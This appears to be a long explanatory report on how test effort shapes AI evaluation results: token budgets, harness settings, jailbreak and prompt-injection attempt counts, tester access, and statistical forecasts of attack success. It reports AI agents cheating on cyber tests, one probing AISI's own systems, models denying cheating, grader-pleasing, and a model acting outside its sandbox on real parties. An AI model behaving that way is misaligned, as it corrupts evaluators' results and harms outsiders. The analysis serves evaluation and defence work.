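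Short cybersecurity tasks test one skill at a time. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) instead uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the agent has to move from machine to machine until it can steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

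No model that AISI tested could complete this range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million, a large budget by published standards, would have reported that no model could complete the full attack. AISI reports that with budgets of up to 100 million, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

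A large token budget couldn't make up for a lack of ability. In the five-model comparison by McFadyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off well before the token limit, apparently because it could get no further. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps, and the other three models were still making progress when their tokens ran out. Sonnet 4.5's plateau is better evidence of a real limit on its ability with this scaffold than a low score at a single budget would have been.

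These results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company, because the networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent started with inside access.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Testers can also change a result without spending more, by changing the model's set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

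The standard and adapted harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction when the record gets long. ARC Prize was writing about an earlier version of the model.

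| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |

The score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before each move with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapted one. Every adapted run in the table also cost less than its standard counterpart. Measuring effort in money or tokens would therefore have made the standard harness look like the more thorough test, although it was the weaker one.

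OpenAI had found the same problem in July 2026 with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect in its own tests of the later model.

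The standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models because it gives each one the same plain interface. Comparing an adapted score with a standard one would be unfair, since Faisal reports that adaptation also raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from 49.8% to 97.5%. The adapted score is a better guide to what people could do with a model, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and offers them to its other customers.

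Nothing about this problem is peculiar to puzzles. A test of a dangerous ability could use a harness that discards the model's reasoning too.

### Cheating

More effort normally reveals ability that the model already had, but it can also produce successes that don't reflect the ability being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task doesn't or shouldn't allow. In cybersecurity tests, an agent has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a particular system. Some agents instead searched the internet for the solution, attacked machines outside the task, or probed the testing software, hoping it would reveal the flag.

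Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted it to. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than others. The counts came from another language model that read the records of each run and may have missed some cases, so they are probably too low.

Undetected cheating could easily change scores as much as the differences in effort described above. If a model honestly solved 30 of 71 tasks and got the flags for six more by cheating, its score would rise from 42% to 51%. AISI's models gained about as many tasks by going from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A longer run also gives an agent more time to look for a shortcut after the intended route has failed, so some late successes are especially suspect. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, an agent ran code on an outside internet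 service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a dependable check. When AISI questioned models about what they had done, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI's staff therefore read the run records by hand for every capability result they publish, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

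Tests graded by a language model have a related weakness, since a model can raise its score by writing what the grader rates highly, without doing the task any better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This could help on a benchmark such as HealthBench, where a language model grades the answers, but not on ARC-AGI-3, where the game determines the score.

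Testers also have to decide how to score a run in which they catch the model cheating. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have found the proper solution if the shortcut hadn't been there. An agent that gets its flag by breaking into the testing software has also shown some hacking ability. Deciding how to score these runs takes time that outside testers may not have before a release. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

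## How do developers and government testers set the effort today?

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how the company tested it. Outsiders learn how much effort went into those tests mainly from these cards, and each developer decides which details to include.

### Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its system card reports several prompt injection tests, including one by Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan selected contest attacks that had worked on several models and measured how often they succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic published the results as charts, and *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the numbers.

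| Model, with reasoning switched on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 did best at every number of attempts tested. GPT-5.1's attack success rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of Opus 4.5 after one attempt and 25 points higher after 100, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 2.7 to 1.4. Willison thinks the figures show that application developers should assume a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

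The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Gray Swan's general benchmark, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, although VentureBeat, a technology news site, presented them as results in coding environments. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, a different Gray Swan product, which is an automated attacker that adapts to the target. Shade also attacked the models while they operated a computer. The table gives Shade's success rates against models without additional safeguards.

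| Model and reasoning setting | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

Someone who took the 63.0% for a coding result would therefore think Opus 4.5 far more vulnerable than the coding test found.

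The 0% attack success rates for computer use are weaker evidence than they look. All the rates after 200 attempts in that test are multiples of one-fourteenth, so Anthropic probably used only about 14 scenarios. If an attack could succeed in 19% of all such scenarios, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing 14 in which it always failed. The small number would also explain why the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic added safeguards, since that is a difference of one scenario in 14.

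Anthropic cites the study by Nasr and colleagues to explain why it uses adaptive attackers, but it doesn't explain why they stop after 200 attempts. The limit was 100 in its test of a browser extension, where it measured success as a share of the attacks each model encountered because models take different routes through a website. The company acknowledges that determined attackers with enough time would probably do better than the attackers in its tests, and it plans to build stronger attacks for computer use.

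VentureBeat describes OpenAI's results for GPT-5, released the same year, as single-attempt figures. Its table comparing the two companies lists attack success rates in coding after one attempt as 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 look 19 times as easy to attack. But the 89% comes from tests by two outside firms, SPLX and NeuralTrust, before OpenAI had patched the model. When Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, the success rates after one attempt differed by a factor of 2.7. VentureBeat warns that the companies' figures measure different things and advises buyers to ask for success rates after 50 and 200 attempts.

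### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers have since described kinds of effort besides the number of attempts. The examples below come from the developers' own publications, outside testers, and commentators who quote the system cards.

| Kind of effort | Model | What the developer or tester disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario in the coding test |
| Attempts | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 or 320 queries per scenario by 16 cooperating copies of a model |
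| Computation | GPT-5.6 | Lowest reasoning setting for safety tests, highest for capability tests |
| Search method | GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks from earlier testing, and new rounds with OpenAI's latest automated attackers |
| Hours | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 16 hours for each task in a test with expert teams |
| Access | Claude Mythos 5 | 43 runs by AISI, with cyber safeguards off and internet access on |

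Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Testing Mythos is therefore more useful for measuring what the model can do, and testing Fable for measuring whether an ordinary user can get it to do so. The difference is large in cybersecurity, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, a low score that holds only as long as nobody gets past the filters.

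Even a stated attempt budget can leave the result unclear. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the Fable 5 system card, gives an adaptive-attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. This is probably the share of attempts that succeeded. If it were the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, Anthropic would have needed at least 240 scenarios, because one success among fewer would exceed 0.41%. If it is the share of attempts, and the attacker always used all 200, there were on average 0.82 successes per scenario. Those successes could all have come from a few scenarios, or as many as 82% of scenarios could have had one each. The 0.41% therefore does not show that Fable 5 was 24 times as hard to attack as Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 10.0% after 200 attempts.

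In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Testing safety at the lowest setting gives a good estimate of how often ordinary users will see a bad answer, but an attacker can pick whichever setting fails most. That may be a low setting, since Opus 4.5 was easier to attack with less reasoning. To know which setting is weakest, a developer would have to attack the model at every setting it offers.

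For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined regression tests, which check that old jailbreaks no longer work, with fresh attacks by its newest automated attackers. The regression tests are static, so passing them shows that OpenAI has fixed the known weaknesses but gives little information about new ones. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, a real improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% in those tests. But the percentage of requests refused doesn't show what happens when someone keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked an earlier model, GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

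Testers measure effort in hours mainly when a test involves people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks for up to 16 hours. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they couldn't have finished it in the time without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

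The teams in this test reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools. A smoother set-up might have produced better reports in the same 16 hours. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't reached the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, but wants to know what result would have changed that decision. Without that information, readers can't judge whether 16 hours was long enough to produce such a result.

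### When a search finds nothing

The number of hours spent testing matters most when testers report finding no successful attack. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. It reportedly involved more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. That figure could mean about six weeks of calendar time or the participants' combined working time, which are very different amounts of effort. If 50 people took part, 1,000 hours of combined work would average 20 hours each.

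Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes unless the developer has said beforehand what counts as a jailbreak. Another jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known attack and doesn't measure how long someone would need to find another.

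In the system card for the next version, Anthropic reports that it hasn't found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim allows for less serious jailbreaks, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

### From 10 minutes to 7 hours

The UK AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem by continuing each attack until it succeeds and reporting how long that took. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one, which the institute describes as an increase of about 40 times.

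The measured time is how long an expert takes to develop a jailbreak that works on a large share of requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a comparable model without safeguards would give. This is a demanding standard, and a person who wanted the answer to only one question might need less time. But the institute thinks a beginner would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

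The 40-fold difference doesn't mean that the newer model's safeguards were 40 times as strong, because the expert had to invent a jailbreak for that model but used an already public weakness on the older one. The 10 minutes spent on the older model therefore leave out the work of whoever discovered that weakness.

The exact ratio could also easily have been different. Five more minutes on the older model would have reduced it from 42 to 28. Another expert might have needed 3 or 15 hours on the newer model, giving a ratio of 18 or 90. The absolute difference is easier to interpret. Getting past the newer safeguards took an expert most of a working day, which might deter someone merely curious but not a determined group with the same skill.

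Testers also change between tests. If the institute's experts had become twice as fast in the six months, the newer model would have taken them about 14 hours at their old speed, and the ratio would have been 84, so 40 would understate the improvement in the safeguards. Better tools have the same effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an automated system, built by government testers, that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. When a program does much of the searching, expert hours can fall even if total effort does not. A trend in hours over several years would therefore mix changes in the safeguards with changes in the testers, unless the same people attacked both old and new models with the same tools.

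The results also depend on which model and subject are tested. The AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took many hours of specialist work. On a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse were often much harder to find than those for other subjects. Models with public weights were broken very quickly, because anyone can remove their refusal training with little effort and switch off any filters. A different pair of tests could therefore have shown almost no progress.

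More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building and testing them.

### How access saves time

Hours are also hard to compare because a tester with better access can do more in each one. Anthropic says that when AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, the specific requests the filters should block, and the criteria for judging answers. It also let them try prototypes before release and was in touch with them daily during critical phases.

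Design documents save time because testers can go straight to the parts most likely to fail. An outsider would have to work out from refusals alone how many filters there are and what each one detects. Knowing the prohibited requests also saves time, since testers don't have to discover the company's limits themselves.

The testers could also see the scores that the filters gave to each attempt, not just whether it got through. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a jailbreak works only if the attacker gets ten yes-or-no choices right at once. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" may have to try all 1,024 combinations. If a score improves with every right choice, the attacker can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish in at most 11 attempts. Real filters are less predictable, but even an imperfect score shows whether an attempt came closer than the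 last.

Anthropic also supplied several versions of the model, from one with no protection to one with every safeguard. Testers could develop an attack on an easier version and then adapt it to versions with stronger safeguards, which is usually quicker than attacking every safeguard at once. They could also compare a jailbreak's output with a full answer from the unprotected version, to check whether the jailbreak had extracted the information or only something that sounded like it.

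With this access, the government testers found several serious weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic says deeper access made more sophisticated discoveries possible, but it doesn't report how long any of them took or how long they would have taken without the documents and scores. Its account is therefore good evidence that access helps, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

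A jailbreak that takes testers 7 hours with design documents and filter scores might take an outsider weeks, or the outsider might never find it. The test isn't unfair, because attackers can keep searching for months after release, and better access partly compensates for the testers' shorter search. But to judge the danger from outsiders, readers need to know what the testers could see as well as how long they took.

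### What limits outside testers

Before a release, the developer's timetable limits how long outsiders can test. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If a test used the full 30 days, one person working normal hours would have about 170 hours, and a team of ten about 1,700. That is ample time for a 7-hour jailbreak, but much tighter for a thorough test of capabilities. The AI Security Institute once spent two weeks improving the software and instructions for one model on cyber tasks. This raised the model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as the original. A tester who had to do the same for a new model would use nearly half the 30 days before starting the main test.

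A testing window can also begin before the model or its safeguards are final, in which case testers may have to repeat some of their work. A developer can effectively extend the window by releasing the model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch in June. At the government's request, it then started with a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks. If testing continues during a staged release, there is more time to find problems before millions of people have access.

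In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded assessors, outside specialists who work within the company for a longer period. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR access similar to that of employees. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

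Assessors who stay for months don't have to fit all their testing into the weeks before a release, and they can learn how a company's systems work. But a right to publish doesn't let them choose how hard to test. They still depend on the developer for the computation if they want 10,000 attempts per request, or 100 million tokens per run, on an unreleased model. OpenAI's agreed scopes also limit what each organisation examines. An assessor who had to stop early could still report it, unless the developer treated the reason as confidential.

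Public contests get around the shortage of testers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan designed with AISI, CAISI and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time. They averaged nearly 600 attacks per person and about 21,000 per model, far more than the 200 attempts per scenario in Anthropic's automated tests. The contest paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from both governments and all three companies, so developers and government testers had the same evidence.

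In a contest, no single party controls the effort. The organisers can set the prizes, rules and closing date, but the participants decide which models to attack and when to give up. A model that looks easy may attract more attempts than one that looks hard. VentureBeat reports that an earlier contest by AISI and Gray Swan drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, with success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The percentages are per attack, so they don't mean that most attackers failed.

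Sometimes testers have to hold back because a stronger test would be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and deliberately gave it internet access, as AISI normally did in such tests at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders and stops models from looking up the solutions, but it removes a resource that a real attacker's model would have.

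## Can a limited test predict what a stronger attack would find?

Testers usually have to stop long before a determined attacker would. They can use statistics to partly predict what another thousand attempts would have found, if those attempts used the same methods as the test.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers try one request n times and every attempt fails. The chance of success per attempt, p, may still be above zero. To find out how large it could be, statisticians look for the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

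(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

Even if all n attempts in a test fail, an attacker who makes another n attempts could still be likely to succeed. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is at its 95% upper confidence limit, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true p may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To rule out more than a 5% chance of success for an attacker with K attempts, testers need about 58 × K failures in a row, or more than 5,800 for an attacker with 100 attempts.

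Testing many requests can limit the share that a stronger attack would break. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that if a share q of requests survives n attempts without a successful attack, at least q^(K/n) survives a larger number of attempts, K. Suppose 100 randomly chosen requests all survive 100 attempts each. With 95% confidence, at least 96% of similar requests would survive 100 attempts, so an attacker making 1,000 attempts per request would succeed on at most 31% of them. For 10,000 attempts, the limit rises to 97.5%, which rules out almost nothing.

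### When requests differ in difficulty

If some attempts succeed, testers can make a forecast as well as set a limit. They first need to describe how p varies between requests. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). The expected share of requests still unbroken after K attempts is then a product, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives in this form:

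b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a request that has survived every attempt so far will also survive the next one. With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the first attempt succeeds on 0.5/10, or 5%, of requests. After 100 failed attempts, the next one succeeds on only 0.5/110, or about 0.45%, of the remaining requests, because earlier attempts have already succeeded on most of the easy ones.

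For large K, the product is close to

Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × K^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first part is a constant, about 3.04 in this example. The second part sets the pace. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−a), which is about a third when a = 0.5. A small a means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so the attack makes slow progress.

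| Attempts per request | ASR if all requests are equally hard | ASR with a = 0.5, b = 9.5 | ASR with a = 0.1, b = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71% | 34% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 48% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97% | 59% |

A test with one attempt per request can't tell these three cases apart. To estimate *a*, testers have to repeat each request and count how often it succeeds.

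### Forecasts for 1,000 and 10,000 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, estimated a from the counts, and predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts. Their main version multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^a to predict the share still unbroken after N. If 30% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and a was 0.5, it would predict that 9.5% would remain unbroken after 1,000.

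Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true one, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns a zero chance of success to a request that failed in all 100 attempts, although such a request may well succeed in the next 900.

The true attack success rate was above 97% in half of the combinations, which left little room for a large error. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which made the models look safer than they were.

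Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, had earlier fitted a curve directly to the ASR, without modelling individual requests:

−log(ASR) = c × N^(−d)

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. The researchers fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate after 10,000 attempts with text, or 7,200 with images or speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points overall, with 4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. Here too, the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

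The two formulas nearly agree when the ASR is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) is then close to the unbroken share, but they can differ at lower rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises straight-line fits because the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and because the early part of a curve may have a different slope from the rest. The paper's Beta fits gave more accurate forecasts for both jailbreaks and tests of ability. It also suggests using most of the attempts on the hardest requests, since whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time makes almost no difference after 1,000 attempts.

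The Beta model was less accurate over a longer range. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used 400 requests and two small Qwen models as targets. It fitted several statistical models to the results of at most 100 random variations of each request, then compared their predictions with the results of 10,000 variations. The Beta model's estimate of the share of requests left unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one target and 1.9 for the other. Biroli's own model, in which the chances of success roughly follow a log-normal distribution, was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both.

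The Beta formula assumes that the exponent settles at a fixed value. In Biroli's data it kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Attacks on the hard requests therefore succeeded faster than the early attempts suggested, which would also explain why the other two methods tended to underestimate success. The judge in the main test was poor, since people confirmed only 14% of the answers it flagged on one of the tested models. But Biroli's forecasting model still gave the best forecasts when stricter judges scored the answers.

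Sometimes the Beta model doesn't fit even the attempts already made. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-3.1-8B behind SAGE, a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering. A repeated version of CodeAttack succeeded on 67% of requests within 100 attempts. They then fitted a modified Beta model that allowed for requests that never succeed. It predicted a success rate of 55.3% after 100 attempts and 64.5% after 1,000, which is still below the rate they had measured after 100. A few requests succeeded almost every time and many succeeded rarely, and a single Beta curve couldn't describe both groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

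### Why more requests can't replace more attempts

Even a model that fits perfectly may give a wrong forecast. Singh and Singh prove that trying each request n times generally doesn't determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many requests the testers use. A request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success on each attempt looks almost the same as an impossible one after 16 attempts, but has an 86% chance of succeeding within 10,000. Two sets of requests can contain different numbers of such cases and still produce exactly the same pattern of successes in a 16-attempt test.

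Singh and Singh used published results in which models had answered each mathematics or programming problem 10,000 times. They calculated what a test with 16 answers per problem could reveal if it had unlimited similar problems. Such a test would leave the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 answers uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 answers per problem, the uncertainty almost vanished for one set of school mathematics problems, where nearly all the remaining failures came from a single hard problem.

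Forecasters who use a Beta curve fill this gap with an assumption. Singh and Singh don't object, but want authors to publish the full range of possible results beside the forecast. A wide range would show readers that the forecast depends mainly on the assumed curve.

### From a test to a release

Releasing a model also multiplies the number of queries it receives, even if nobody is attacking it. A failure with a 1 in 100,000 chance per query has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

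Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any have occurred. They measure the probability that each test query produces the bad output, which is informative even when the model actually refuses. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as floods, suggests that these scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers extend the line to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce the bad output.

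One study used 100 to 1,000 test queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

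They also predicted the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of about 20. A simpler log-normal forecast was off by a factor of about 300.

The forecasts of the worst query were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk, unlike those of SABER and Best-of-N. In most of these tests, though, the bad output was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A real model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

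A forecast can also help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget. Jones and colleagues chose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by a better, more expensive one. Using forecasts, they picked the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked correctly 79% of the time.

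### When the attacker changes method

These methods predict the result of more attempts of the same kind. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who learn from earlier attempts, and Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt to the model. A new attack has its own distribution of p, and results from the old attack may not predict it well.

When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a second jailbreak technique, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Even a perfect forecast for Best-of-N alone would have overstated the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 22.

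Learning from failure can have a similar effect. In the control by Jain and colleagues, attackers who couldn't see their earlier attempts failed 540 times in a row. This puts the upper limit on their success rate at about 0.56% per attempt, or at most an 8% chance of winning a contest of 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 36% of their contests.

Zhang and colleagues compared Best-of-N with the repeated version of CodeAttack on three models. Each attack made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests.

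| Target | Best-of-N, no defence | CodeAttack, no defence | Best-of-N, with SAGE | CodeAttack, with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 95% | 3% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

On Qwen, the two attacks looked almost equally strong until the researchers added the defence. Best-of-N then failed 10,000 times in a row, which put an upper limit of 0.03% on its average chance of success per attempt. This limit was valid only for Best-of-N. CodeAttack succeeded on 1.77% of attempts, about 59 times the limit.

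Many of the successes were less serious than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with specific, usable details, CodeAttack's success rates against SAGE fell to 24%, 8% and 1%. The result for Gemma was also unstable: even without this stricter count, a second run gave 8% instead of 15%.

### Can weak attacks rank models correctly?

A weak attack may still show which of two models is safer. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 small open models with six automated attacks, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. It also checked how well faster tests predicted the results of those attacks. The fastest test sent each request once, unchanged. It took about a second per request, compared with nearly half an hour for the six attacks.

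The plain requests ranked the models in almost the same order as the full set of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). But they usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models on which the full set almost always succeeded. A developer could therefore use the plain requests to choose the most promising of several versions of a model, but not to estimate how often a serious attack would succeed. The ranking became unreliable with fewer than about 50 requests, because several models then scored zero.

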